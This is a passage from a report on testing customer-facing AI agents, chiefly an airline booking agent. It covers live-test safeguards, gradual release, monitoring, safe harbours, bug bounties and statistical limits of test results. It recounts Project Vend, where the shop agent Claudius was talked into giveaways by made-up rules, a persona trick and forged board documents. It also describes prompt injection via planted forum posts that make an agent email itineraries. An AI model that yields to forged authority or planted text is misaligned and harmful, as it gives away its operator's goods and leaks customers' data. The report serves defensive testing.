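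Vendo handled everyone's orders together. An airline's agent normally has a separate conversation with each customer, so it is less likely to confuse their requests in this way. But its customers share the booking system, so a seat that was free when the agent offered it may be gone when the customer accepts. Testers can check this in staging by having two invented passengers accept the last seat at the same moment. They should not try this on the live system, where Travelport tells testers never to book a flight's last seat.

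Fraud checks differ too. Duffel's test mode refuses real cards and supplies test cards with fixed results, such as a payment declined for insufficient funds. On the live system, the card company and the airline may judge each payment by its amount, its origin and the customer's recent behaviour. If a tester makes 50 suspicious requests from one account, a fraud check may lock the account. The attack would then be recorded as a failure, even if the agent had agreed to every request.

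The testers therefore need to record which component stopped each attack. They could ask the airline to exempt their accounts from fraud checks. This would show more clearly how the agent behaves but make the attack look easier than it is for a criminal. A few more attempts without the exemption would show whether the fraud checks catch attacks that the agent misses.

### Records and changes during the test

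The airline can record everything in a copy, including the passages that the search retrieved and each tool's exact output. Live systems often record less. The AI Verify Foundation found that not all applications keep detailed enough traces in production, and testers in the pilot complained that they could not see inside the applications. If the live agent quotes the wrong fee and the log contains only the conversation, nobody can tell whether it retrieved an old page or misread the right one, so the airline would not know whether to delete the page or change the model.

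The test at Changi General Hospital shows why intermediate records are useful. The hospital's application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends how often to re-examine the patient. SoftServe, the testing firm, checked the final recommendation and also compared the extracted facts with an expert's list. It then put the facts through the decision tree in the standard medical guidelines and compared the result with the application's advice. These two comparisons can show whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guidelines, and ordinary scripts can make both.

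The system can change during a live test. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, received 67 responses to a proposal for testing AI in live use. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that some respondents said suppliers continuously update large models without users being able to see the changes. An airline testing its AI agent for three weeks might unknowingly attack one model in the first week and another in the third. Someone might also correct a help page halfway through, and an attack that depended on the old text would stop working for reasons unrelated to the agent.

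In a development copy, the airline can freeze the model, the prompt and the pages if its supplier offers a fixed model version. On the live system, it can attach a version number to every conversation and repeat a small set of questions each day. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the system had changed. The airline needs to ask each question several times because testers in Singapore found that the same application can answer the same input differently.

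### How to make a live test safe

Once the right people have given permission, which the next section discusses, the airline can limit the harm of a live test in several ways. The simplest is to use test accounts for invented passengers, as in staging, so that testers can prove a leak without opening a customer's record. They should not guess reservation numbers, because they might open a real customer's reservation.

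Testers also need to mark test bookings. Travelport tells testers who make bookings in pre-production through an ordinary agency code to write "test booking" in the telephone field, where airlines can see it. It also suggests sending the airline a separate remark, but warns that the airline may ignore it. The same precautions would make sense for a live booking. Travelport advises against live tests unless they are absolutely necessary, and Amadeus Discover forbids test bookings in production.

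When a live booking is unavoidable, Travelport's rules reduce the chance of displacing a real traveller:

- Choose a date six to nine months ahead and avoid holidays.
- Don't book a hotel for the same night, because cancelling after 16:00 costs a fee.
- Hire an economy car, since luxury cars are scarce.
- Cancel at once, and get an acknowledgement or cancellation number for hotels and cars.
- Avoid famous or inappropriate passenger names, which can cause security scares.

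A spending cap limits the financial damage if the agent does something unexpected. Duffel's customers can pay for live flights from a prepaid balance, according to Duffel's *How do I go live once I've built my integration*. If testers put £200 in the account and the agent tries to book a £300 flight, Duffel rejects the booking, so they can't lose more than £200 on flights. The balance doesn't limit refunds, so the refund tool needs its own limit.

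The airline also needs a stop procedure that specifies which events end the test and who can end it. Those events should include any sign of a real customer's data, any transaction outside the test accounts and any slowdown that customers might notice. That person needs a way to switch off the agent's booking tools immediately, without waiting for an engineer. The team should rehearse the shutdown in staging, because a switch that hides the chat window may leave actions running in the background.

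Support staff, or at least their supervisors, need to know about the test. If a simulated passenger hints at self-harm and the live AI agent correctly transfers her to an employee, the employee may believe the story, call the emergency services and keep a genuine caller waiting. The airline should run such conversations in staging, with an informed colleague taking the transfer. To find out whether staff notice an ordinary fraud attempt, it can tell only the shift supervisor.

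Testers who come across personal data despite these precautions should stop, write down what kind of data appeared and how, and tell the airline's privacy officer, who decides what the law requires the airline to report or keep. They should then delete the data everywhere it has gone. Many of Singapore's testers worked on their own platforms. On such a platform, a leaked itinerary might end up in the tester's logs, in a screenshot and with the company that runs the LLM judge. It is much easier to list these places before the test than to search for them afterwards.

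### Project Vend: the same kind of shop with different customers

Customers also affect what a live test finds, as Anthropic's Project Vend shows. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which had already tested models on a simulated vending business, let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop took real payments, but part of it was simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler.

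In the first phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic reports that its employees immediately tried to make it misbehave. The agent refused orders for sensitive items, but employees talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but brought them back within days.

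For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and improved the tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect money before ordering, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A human still had to approve its purchases. Anthropic also added a second agent to manage the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, and weeks with a loss became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

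The manager deserves only part of the credit, if any. It approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied, and while discounts fell, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic also acknowledges that its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, which may explain some of the apparent improvement. An airline that counts attacks on its live agent each month could be misled in the same way, because the count will fall when pranksters lose interest, even if the agent is as easy to fool as before.

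Anthropic then gave Wall Street Journal reporters versions of both set-ups to test in their newsroom. Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, which To Vima republished, describes three weeks of the test. The first version kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and the agent announced a temporary giveaway. Another cited a company rule he had made up, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, gave it away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. After a week, the journalists got the second version, with the newer Sonnet 4.5 model and the manager. It resisted until a reporter produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never happened.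 The manager accepted them, and everything was free again.

| | Anthropic's offices | The newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| First set-up | Lost money through discounts and poor pricing | Strict with a few users, then gave stock away to many |
| Second set-up | Rarely had a loss-making week | Resisted at first, then accepted forged documents |

The second row is the more useful comparison. A set-up that had mostly become profitable among Anthropic's employees failed within about two weeks among journalists. The employees had tested the agent for months, but the journalists brought new tricks and a strong incentive to get a good story. Other things changed too. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its instructions because its context window, the text a model can process at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones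 it offers to the public, so the newsroom result may overstate how easily its ordinary products could be manipulated.

An airline that first offers its booking agent to employees or loyal customers may get similarly encouraging results. Before it opens the agent to everyone, it should pay outsiders to try to get free flights and let them use forged documents and very long conversations. It could also limit conversation length and start each conversation with a clean history, which Claudius could not do because it had to run the shop for weeks.

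### Gradual release

In a gradual release, the airline gives the new agent to a small share of customers while the rest keep using the old one or speak to employees. It then increases the share if nothing serious goes wrong. These customers should be a random sample, because volunteers may be more patient or better informed than the average passenger.

Suppose the airline has 10,000 customer conversations a day and the new agent has a fault that harms one customer in 1,000. If 1% of customers get the agent, the fault has a 95% chance of occurring at least once within about 30 days. If 10% get it, the fault has the same chance of occurring within about three days. In both cases, the fault will have harmed about three customers by then, so a smaller release does not by itself reduce the number of people harmed before a fault shows up.

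The smaller release helps when the airline is slow to notice. If nobody notices the fault for a week after it first occurs, it will harm about one more customer at 1%, seven at 10% and 70 at full release. A sensible airline would therefore start small and expand only after it has shown that it can detect failures quickly. It can test this by using its own accounts to cause a harmless error and measuring how long its staff take to find it.

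In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, financial firms try out AI systems in real use with the regulator's support. Respondents to the FCA's proposal expected such tests to show how systems perform with real data, real customers and the firm's other software. Many also argued that weaknesses missed in tests can appear in use. These are opinions rather than test results. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* says that the second group of firms, some of which have customer-facing applications, began testing in April 2026 and that the evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027.

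### What monitoring misses

After the release, the airline monitors real conversations for failures that its tests missed. It might use an LLM judge to review a sample, and it might also compare each quoted fare with the fare record and track how often the agent transfers customers to employees. Monitoring can also reveal drift, a gradual change in what customers ask or how well the system answers. For example, if a government introduces a new transit visa, questions about it will become more common, and the agent's old answers will be wrong.

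Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts of why such monitoring is difficult. They did not measure how many failures it misses, but several of the problems would clearly affect the booking agent. For example, nobody may know the right answer at the time. If the agent wrongly promises a bereavement refund, the conversation looks successful, and the airline learns of the mistake only when the customer applies for the refund weeks later.

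Customer feedback won't fill this gap. A participant in one of NIST's workshops warned that customers tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A passenger pleased with a false promise has no reason to complain yet. Someone the agent wrongly refused may leave the chat without telling anyone.

The logs may also be spread across several systems. The chat provider has the conversation, the airline has the booking and a payment company has the refund. Unless all three store the same reference number, the airline can't easily find cases where the agent said it had paid a refund but hadn't. Privacy rules may also prevent the airline from combining or keeping these records, since a conversation about a missed flight can mention an illness or a death in the family.

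Alarms based on averages are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose 12% of 500 daily conversations normally end with a transfer to an employee, and the airline sets an alarm at 15%. Chance alone would trigger it on about nine days a year. But if one customer in 200 asks about bereavement fares and the agent starts transferring all of them, the overall rate rises by at most half a percentage point, far too little to trigger it. The airline can track transfers on that topic separately, but only if it has already thought of the topic.

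Monitoring also can't show how the agent would respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet. The airline therefore has to keep running its own attacks on the agent, in staging and occasionally live, even when monitoring shows no problems.

### A testing sequence for the booking agent

The airline could divide the tests among four stages. Each stage deals with failures that are cheaper or safer to find there than later.

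| Stage | What to test | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Development copy | Honest requests and known attacks with mock tools | The agent follows the fare rules and asks before it changes anything |
| Staging copy | The full grid of attacks, data theft between invented passengers, mass cancellations, planted text, overload and the stop procedure | No hard invariant fails, and the settings and permissions match the live system's |
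| Limited release | Ordinary questions checked against current fares, a few marked bookings from test accounts, and persistent outsiders with a spending cap | Staff detect deliberate errors quickly, and enough conversations have taken place to reveal rare faults |
| Full release | Daily repeat questions, samples of real conversations and occasional attacks from test accounts | None, but a major change sends the agent back to an earlier stage |

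How much testing the airline repeats depends on the change. If it corrects a baggage page, a few questions to the live agent should be enough to check that the agent no longer quotes the old allowance. A new model or system prompt should go through staging again, including the regression suite. A new tool, such as one that pays refunds, should go through both staging and the limited release again, because it creates a way to lose money that the earlier live tests could not have covered.

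## Who may test a live system, and who repairs what is found?

Testers need the airline's permission before they attack the live booking agent. That permission may not be enough, because other companies supply parts of the agent and set their own rules for testing it.

### The parties behind one chat window

The airline is the deployer. It may have built the agent on one company's platform with a second company's model, and run it on a third company's servers. One firm can fill several of these roles, as Microsoft does when it hosts an agent and supplies the platform.

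| Party | What it controls | What a tester needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | System prompt, help pages, tool permissions | Written permission that names the systems, accounts and dates |
| Agent platform | The software that connects the model to the tools | Whatever its testing policy requires, and some platforms allow no customer tests |
| Model provider | The model and its built-in safeguards | Authorisation to try to bypass those safeguards |
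| Hosting firm | Servers and network | Often nothing in advance, if the test follows the published rules |
| Passengers | Their own data | Nobody can ask them all, so the test has to avoid their data |

Microsoft stopped requiring approval for security tests on Azure, its cloud service, in June 2017. An outside tester still needs explicit written authorisation from the customer who owns the system, and Microsoft does not grant it on the customer's behalf. Microsoft bans overload attacks and any use of other people's passwords, but it encourages testers to try to bypass a system prompt, provided that they stay within their own part of the cloud or have the owner's permission. It may interrupt even a legitimate test, so testers should keep their authorisation at hand.

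Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is stricter about its contact-centre service. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* forbids security tests by customers because of the risk of damage. Load tests need approval at least two weeks ahead and must take place between 6 pm and 6 am. The customer is liable for any damage, even if the test was approved. It is unclear whether AWS would count an attempt to talk an agent into a refund as a security test, so an airline that uses the service should ask before trying this.

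Model providers restrict attacks on their safeguards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to circumvent safeguards, though OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners. The policies do not define "unsolicited", so a test requested by the airline but not by OpenAI might still count as unsolicited.

The hacking section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows security tests that the system's owner has authorised. The platform abuse section prohibits bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products, for example by prompt injection, without Anthropic's prior authorisation. If the airline's agent runs on Claude, a tester who talks it into waiving a fare rule is arguably attacking only the airline's rule, while one who tries to get weapon-making instructions from it is also attacking Anthropic's safeguards. The policy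 doesn't state this distinction, so the airline should ask Anthropic which tests need its authorisation and get the answer in writing.

A test can also set off the provider's monitoring. Deployers can send OpenAI an identifier for each end user, and if OpenAI detects possible abuse, it may delay replies to that user. Testers should have their own identifiers, because otherwise real passengers could get slower replies, or the airline could mistake the delay for a fault in its agent.

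Testers who use a model to write attacks may need permission for that too. Anthropic runs a verification programme that adjusts its models' cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, with one tier for authorised red-teaming.

### The legal position of an uninvited tester

Someone who types an ordinary question into a public chatbot is using it as its owner intended. The Markup's reporters did little more than that with New York City's business chatbot. The legal risk grows when a tester bypasses a restriction or accesses someone else's data.

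In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and many violations are also crimes. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who circumvent the technical protection of copyrighted works. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI companies could use both laws against researchers, though it acknowledges that applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to adversarial prompts is legally complicated. It points out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

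In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research covers the search for "a security flaw or vulnerability". An application that leaks a customer's itinerary clearly has such a flaw, but one that falsely promises a refund may not. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing testers or other countries from prosecuting them.

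A tester who breaks the terms of service can lose access even without a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that it reproduced copyrighted material. Suspended testers can soon lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

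Anthropic's policy applies to the end users of products built on Claude, who would include the airline's passengers. A passenger who has never seen it could argue that she did not agree to it, but the airline could still block her account.

### What a safe harbour promises

Researchers can end up in a dispute with a company even when it has invited them to report flaws. This happened to Pen Test Partners when a Eurostar executive brought up blackmail. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to act against researchers who follow its rules.

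Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers make two promises to researchers. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would not sue, would treat the research as authorised access, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, would offer a transparent appeal, and would restore any account it had wrongly penalised.

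In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

These promises do not prevent criminal charges, which are up to prosecutors, although a statement that the access was authorised would presumably help the defence. Protection also depends on whether the researcher acted in good faith, and when Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A researcher can't rely on such a promise, because the company may interpret it as it likes after an embarrassing finding.

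The evidence that legal fears hold back research is informal. Longpre and colleagues drew on conversations among themselves and with colleagues, which they note leaves out people who were too worried to start. Their proposal had some effect. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include research on model safety after reading a draft. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

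HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action against researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports them if third parties make claims against them. Under HackerOne's accompanying guidance, the company may not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, but these two conditions directly address the problem of leaving protection to the company's sole discretion.

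The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the airline adopted it, a tester could attack the system prompt and the booking tools without fear of reprisal from the airline, but the model provider could still suspend the tester's account. The airline would need the provider's separate agreement to prevent this. GitHub, the code-hosting company, has a partial solution for its own bounty programme. Before it shares the substance of a report with another affected company, it requires that company to promise not to sue the researcher.

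Companies have reason to be cautious, because an attacker who gets caught can claim to be a researcher, and a provider that sees only the prompts may be unable to tell the difference. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. For suspended accounts, where the decision has to come sooner, they suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance. Advance vetting would work less well for a customer who discovers a flaw by accident.

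Publishing a weakness before it is repaired can harm customers. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate publication dates with it. OpenAI selects and commissions its own network of outside red-teamers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. This gives OpenAI more control over the tests, but also lets the company choose its examiners.

The strongest objection to legally protecting people who test a live booking agent is that even a well-meaning tester can take a seat from a passenger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, recommends conditional protection instead of blanket immunity, and notes that companies can grant it by contract without waiting for legislation. An airline could protect anyone who tests its information chatbot but allow attacks on its booking tools only from test accounts it issues.

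### What bug bounties pay for

A company that offers a safe harbour promises only that it will not penalise researchers for testing its system. If it runs a bug bounty, it also pays them, so it has to decide which failures to pay for.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, alongside its existing one for security flaws. The new bounty pays for reports of attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. Google and Microsoft also concentrate on concrete harm. Google's programme covers unauthorised actions and data theft and pays up to $30,000 per issue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Microsoft also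 pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its Copilot products, but nothing for moderate or low-severity ones.

A data leak usually has an identifiable victim and a specific repair, such as limiting a look-up tool to the customer's own records. A rude answer often has neither. Its wording may change on the next attempt, and the provider can only make such answers rarer. If companies paid for each one, they would also receive an almost unlimited number of reports.

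The severity of the possible harm matters more than the method in deciding which findings earn a reward. OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak that defeats its safeguards against biological misuse.

The requirement that an attack work half the time makes reports easier to verify, but it can exclude serious weaknesses. A planted forum post that hijacks the airline's agent in 20% of conversations would not qualify, yet if 1,000 passengers asked questions that retrieved the post, it would affect about 200 of them. An airline that runs its own bounty should consider how many people an attack can reach as well as how reliably it works.

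The airline's bounty should also cover some false answers, although OpenAI's excludes them. OpenAI does not set its customers' refund rules, so it has little reason to pay for reports of wrong answers about them. An airline is responsible for its own rules, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The airline could pay for reports of false statements about refunds, eligibility or travel documents when an honest question repeatedly produces them, and still exclude bad jokes.

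Some programmes now handle security findings and harmful or misleading output together. Intigriti's *Human ingenuity fuels security research. AI makes it more necessary*, a page advertising the company's bounty services, describes scoring security findings with CVSS, the standard system for rating technical flaws, and harmful or misleading output with a custom severity table. It also sets rules for chains, in which one failure makes another possible. For example, a forged identity check, the danger discussed in the Eurostar case, is only false text until a booking tool accepts it and opens another passenger's reservation. If separate teams each received half of such a report, both might reject it as minor. OpenAI reduces this risk by letting its safety and security teams pass reports to each other.

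### Who repairs what

In *DEF CON 33*, Bozdemir reports that Jason Ross of the software company Salesforce distinguishes jailbreaks, which attack a model's guardrails, from prompt injection, which attacks the application's logic. The deployer can only limit what a successful injection achieves, because the underlying weakness is in the model. Repairs therefore can't be divided simply by assigning jailbreaks to the model provider and prompt injection to the deployer.

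For each of four possible findings, the table lists who can contain the failure immediately and who can remove its cause.

| Finding | Who can contain it now | Who can remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent quotes an old baggage allowance | The airline deletes the old page | The airline, by keeping its pages current |
| A visitor can forge earlier messages in the chat | The airline switches off the booking tools | The platform, by keeping the conversation on its server |
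| A forum post makes the agent email an itinerary to a stranger | The airline restricts who can receive emails | Nobody completely, though the model provider and the platform can make it rarer |
| The agent explains how to make a weapon | The airline adds an output filter | Mainly the model provider, through training and safeguards |

The forum post is the finding the companies are most likely to leave unrepaired, because each can deny responsibility. The model provider can say that the airline gave its agent too much access, the platform can say that its software worked as designed, and the airline can say that the model should have ignored the post. Each would be partly right, but the itinerary could still leak. A bounty may not help, because OpenAI's covers its own products and a report about an airline's agent may not qualify.

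One company's repair can also leave part of the problem for another company to fix. Microsoft blocked the injections that Zenity reported, but each deployer still decides how many customer records its agent can open.

Deployers often know little about what the platform provider has already tested. Salesforce carries out penetration tests on Agentforce, its platform for building agents. According to its public page, Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) confirms which tests took place but contains no details of vulnerabilities or findings. Publishing those details could help attackers, but without them an airline that uses Agentforce can't tell whether Salesforce already knows about a flaw the airline's testers have found. If a platform forbids customer tests, the airline depends entirely on the provider's testing.

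The airline should therefore remain responsible for every finding until another company accepts it in writing. It can contain the failure the same day, for example by turning off the email tool, and pursue a permanent repair afterwards. Its contracts with the platform and the model provider should name a contact for findings, set a deadline for replies and allow a retest. The airline has the strongest incentive to follow up because passengers will complain to it rather than to the model provider.

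### Which rules require testing

A duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine is different from a duty to test it. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI can still reveal a customer's itinerary to anyone who asks.

For an ordinary support chatbot, the EU AI Act requires disclosure but does not specifically require red-teaming. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An airline that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name can count as the provider under the Act. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, stresses that these rules took effect even though the penalties for high-risk systems are on hold.

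The delay comes from an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The regulation postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports only one extension for the transparency duties, which gives makers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated.

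The high-risk list includes some customer-facing systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. A bank's agent that decides on loans would face much stricter duties than one that explains how to apply. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that companies will struggle to meet the Act's evidence requirements without repeatable adversarial testing. That prediction is sensible for high-risk systems, but it does not mean the Act requires such testing for an airline's baggage chatbot.

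The Act explicitly requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially for large-scale risks. The airline can't learn from those tests whether its own look-up tool reveals strangers' bookings.

Contracts can impose similar duties outside the EU. Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot built on Claude to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the interface. Its general rules for such chatbots do not require deployers to do red-teaming.

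Singapore encourages testing through the Starter Kit, the voluntary guidance described earlier, but does not require it. According to the AI Verify Foundation, some participants in the country's assurance pilot asked for accreditation of testing firms and for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is also voluntary. It includes adversarial testing by outsiders. A deployer might seek certification because a business customer or insurer asks for it. Anyone relying on a certificate should check which version of the agent the testers attacked and which tools the agent had.

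## How well do test results predict what happens with real customers?

Customers ask an application different things than red-team testers do, some of them persist for longer, and there are far more of them. If testers get an agent to show them someone else's itinerary, that is strong evidence that a customer could do so too. The share of tests that fail is much weaker evidence of how often customers will see a failure.

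No published study appears to have compared the red-team results of a group of support agents with their later incidents. The best available evidence comes from a small US government pilot, some basic statistics, two public competitions and a study of ChatGPT.

### The same applications with scripts, attackers and ordinary users

NIST's ARIA programme puts the same application through three kinds of test. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). In model testing, NIST entered a fixed script of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, ordinary people used it for an everyday task.

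In the ARIA pilot, NIST tested the submitted applications in its own environment, not with their makers' customers. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) treats them as systems in the final stages of testing before release, so they most resemble staging copies. Each of the pilot's three scenarios is a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

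| Scenario | What the application should do | The risk it represents |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing what happens after a given episode | Disclosing restricted information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that suit a person's diet and preferences | Serving some groups of people worse than others |
| Pathfinder | Give factual travel advice | Confidently stating falsehoods |

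For Pathfinder, the script had five questions about a weekend trip to Baltimore, including how the best route changes if one traveller uses a wheelchair. The red teamers tried to make the application state falsehoods, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. The field testers planned their own trips.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the pilot's risk score is calculated. The score runs from 0 to 10, and higher is worse. Trained annotators label the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers fill in questionnaires. Each answer is converted to a number from 0 to 10. The researchers average the answers to each question, then average across questions, using medians for field testing. Finally, they average the annotators' score with the testers' score. For example, annotators gave Pathfinder's red-team conversations 3.52 and the red teamers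 gave them 2.24, so the red-teaming score is 2.88. The application's overall score is the highest of its three test scores.

NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because each row is a different application with a different task. None of the tests can replace the others, since each kind produced the worst score for one of the three applications. A team that used only scripted prompts would have thought Pathfinder nearly faultless, and one that used only field testing would have missed most of Meal Planner's problems.

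One reason red-teaming results may not predict what happens with real customers is that red-teaming and field testing measure different things. In the plan by Schwartz and colleagues, red-teaming measures how many bad outcomes testers can produce and under what conditions, while field testing measures how often people encounter those outcomes in regular use.

Meal Planner scored 6.30 with the annotators of its scripted test but only 2.03 on the field testers' own questionnaires. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Users may have missed mistakes that annotators noticed. The application may handle isolated automated prompts badly but do better in a conversation. Or the script may not resemble real meal planning. One prompt, for example, asks for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". An airline with the same gap would need to know which explanation applies.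 If users are missing mistakes, its passengers are already getting bad answers, but if the script is unrealistic, the airline should rewrite it.

The TV Spoilers results support the idea that users miss rule violations. The typical field tester reported no spoilers, a score of 0.0, but annotators who read the conversations gave rule violations a score of 3.26. A violation could also mean withholding information that the application was allowed to give, which a viewer would find hard to notice. A passenger would have similar trouble noticing that an agent was wrong to say no refund was available.

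The pilot is too small to support precise conclusions. The published scores have no margins of error and draw on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers. Meal Planner's overall score comes entirely from the scripted test, which had small samples. In their first, uncalibrated labels, the annotators recorded 185 violations and could not decide in 111 other cases. The field testers also had little at stake, since bad advice from Pathfinder would not make them miss a real flight.

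### What a test without failures shows

If the airline's booking agent fails in 0.1% of conversations, a test of 1,500 independent conversations, the size of a large Parloa test, will reveal at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

More than one in five such tests would therefore find no failures. If the airline has 10,000 conversations a day, the same agent would fail about ten customers daily.

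The airline can also run the calculation in reverse to estimate how high the true failure rate could still be after 1,500 conversations without a failure. The usual upper limit is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Solving (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.2%, so the airline can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.2%. Dividing three by the number of conversations gives approximately the same limit.

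A rate of 0.2% would still mean 20 failures a day. To lower the upper limit to one a day, the airline would need about 30,000 test conversations without a failure. That much testing may be worthwhile for wrong answers about baggage, but it is a poor way to establish that the agent never shows someone another customer's itinerary. An engineer can get better evidence in an afternoon by confirming that the look-up tool can open only the verified customer's bookings.

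### Conversations that resemble each other

The 0.2% limit assumes that the conversations are independent, but conversations from the same scenario usually are not. Suppose the test has 30 scenarios with 50 conversations each, and in one scenario every simulated customer claims that an employee has already approved a free change. If the agent checks such claims properly, it will probably resist nearly all of them, whatever the route or the customer's tone, so the last 40 conversations add little to what the first ten showed.

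Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent conversations the test is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of conversations and m is the number per scenario. The correlation ρ ranges from 0, when conversations in a scenario are no more alike than any others, to 1, when they all succeed or fail together. The table shows the approximate effect on a test with no failures.

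| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of conversations | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 758 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 254 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

If a test produces no failures, the airline can't use it to estimate the correlation, because it can't see whether failures cluster. It could instead look at failures from an earlier version of the agent. If most of them came from two or three scenarios, the correlation is high.

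Adding scenarios helps more than repeating each one more often. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 scenarios of five conversations each give about as much information as 1,070 independent conversations, and the limit falls from 1.2% to 0.3% for the same total of 1,500 conversations. Writing the extra scenarios takes more thought than running them.

### Customers who behave differently from testers

Even with perfectly independent conversations, the limit applies only to customers who resemble the simulated ones. The rate across all customers depends on how common each kind of customer is:

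overall failure rate = sum of (share of customers in each group × failure rate in that group)

For instance, 2% of the airline's customers might have a connection on a partner airline, a case no test scenario covers. If the agent gives one in five of them the wrong rules, the overall failure rate is at least 0.4%, twice the limit that the clean test seemed to guarantee.

Test results can also overstate the risk. If an agent gives in to 20% of prepared attacks but only one customer in 1,000 tries such an attack, the attacks succeed in 0.02% of conversations. The share of customers who try can rise suddenly, though. After screenshots of the Chevrolet chatbot spread, people came to the dealership's website specifically to trick the chatbot.

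Many red-team exercises deliberately choose testers who are unlike customers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a follow-up to the ARIA pilot at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024. The organisers selected red teamers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers and had them attack office software. Choosing skilled attackers helps find weaknesses, but their success rate doesn't predict what happens when an average customer types a question.

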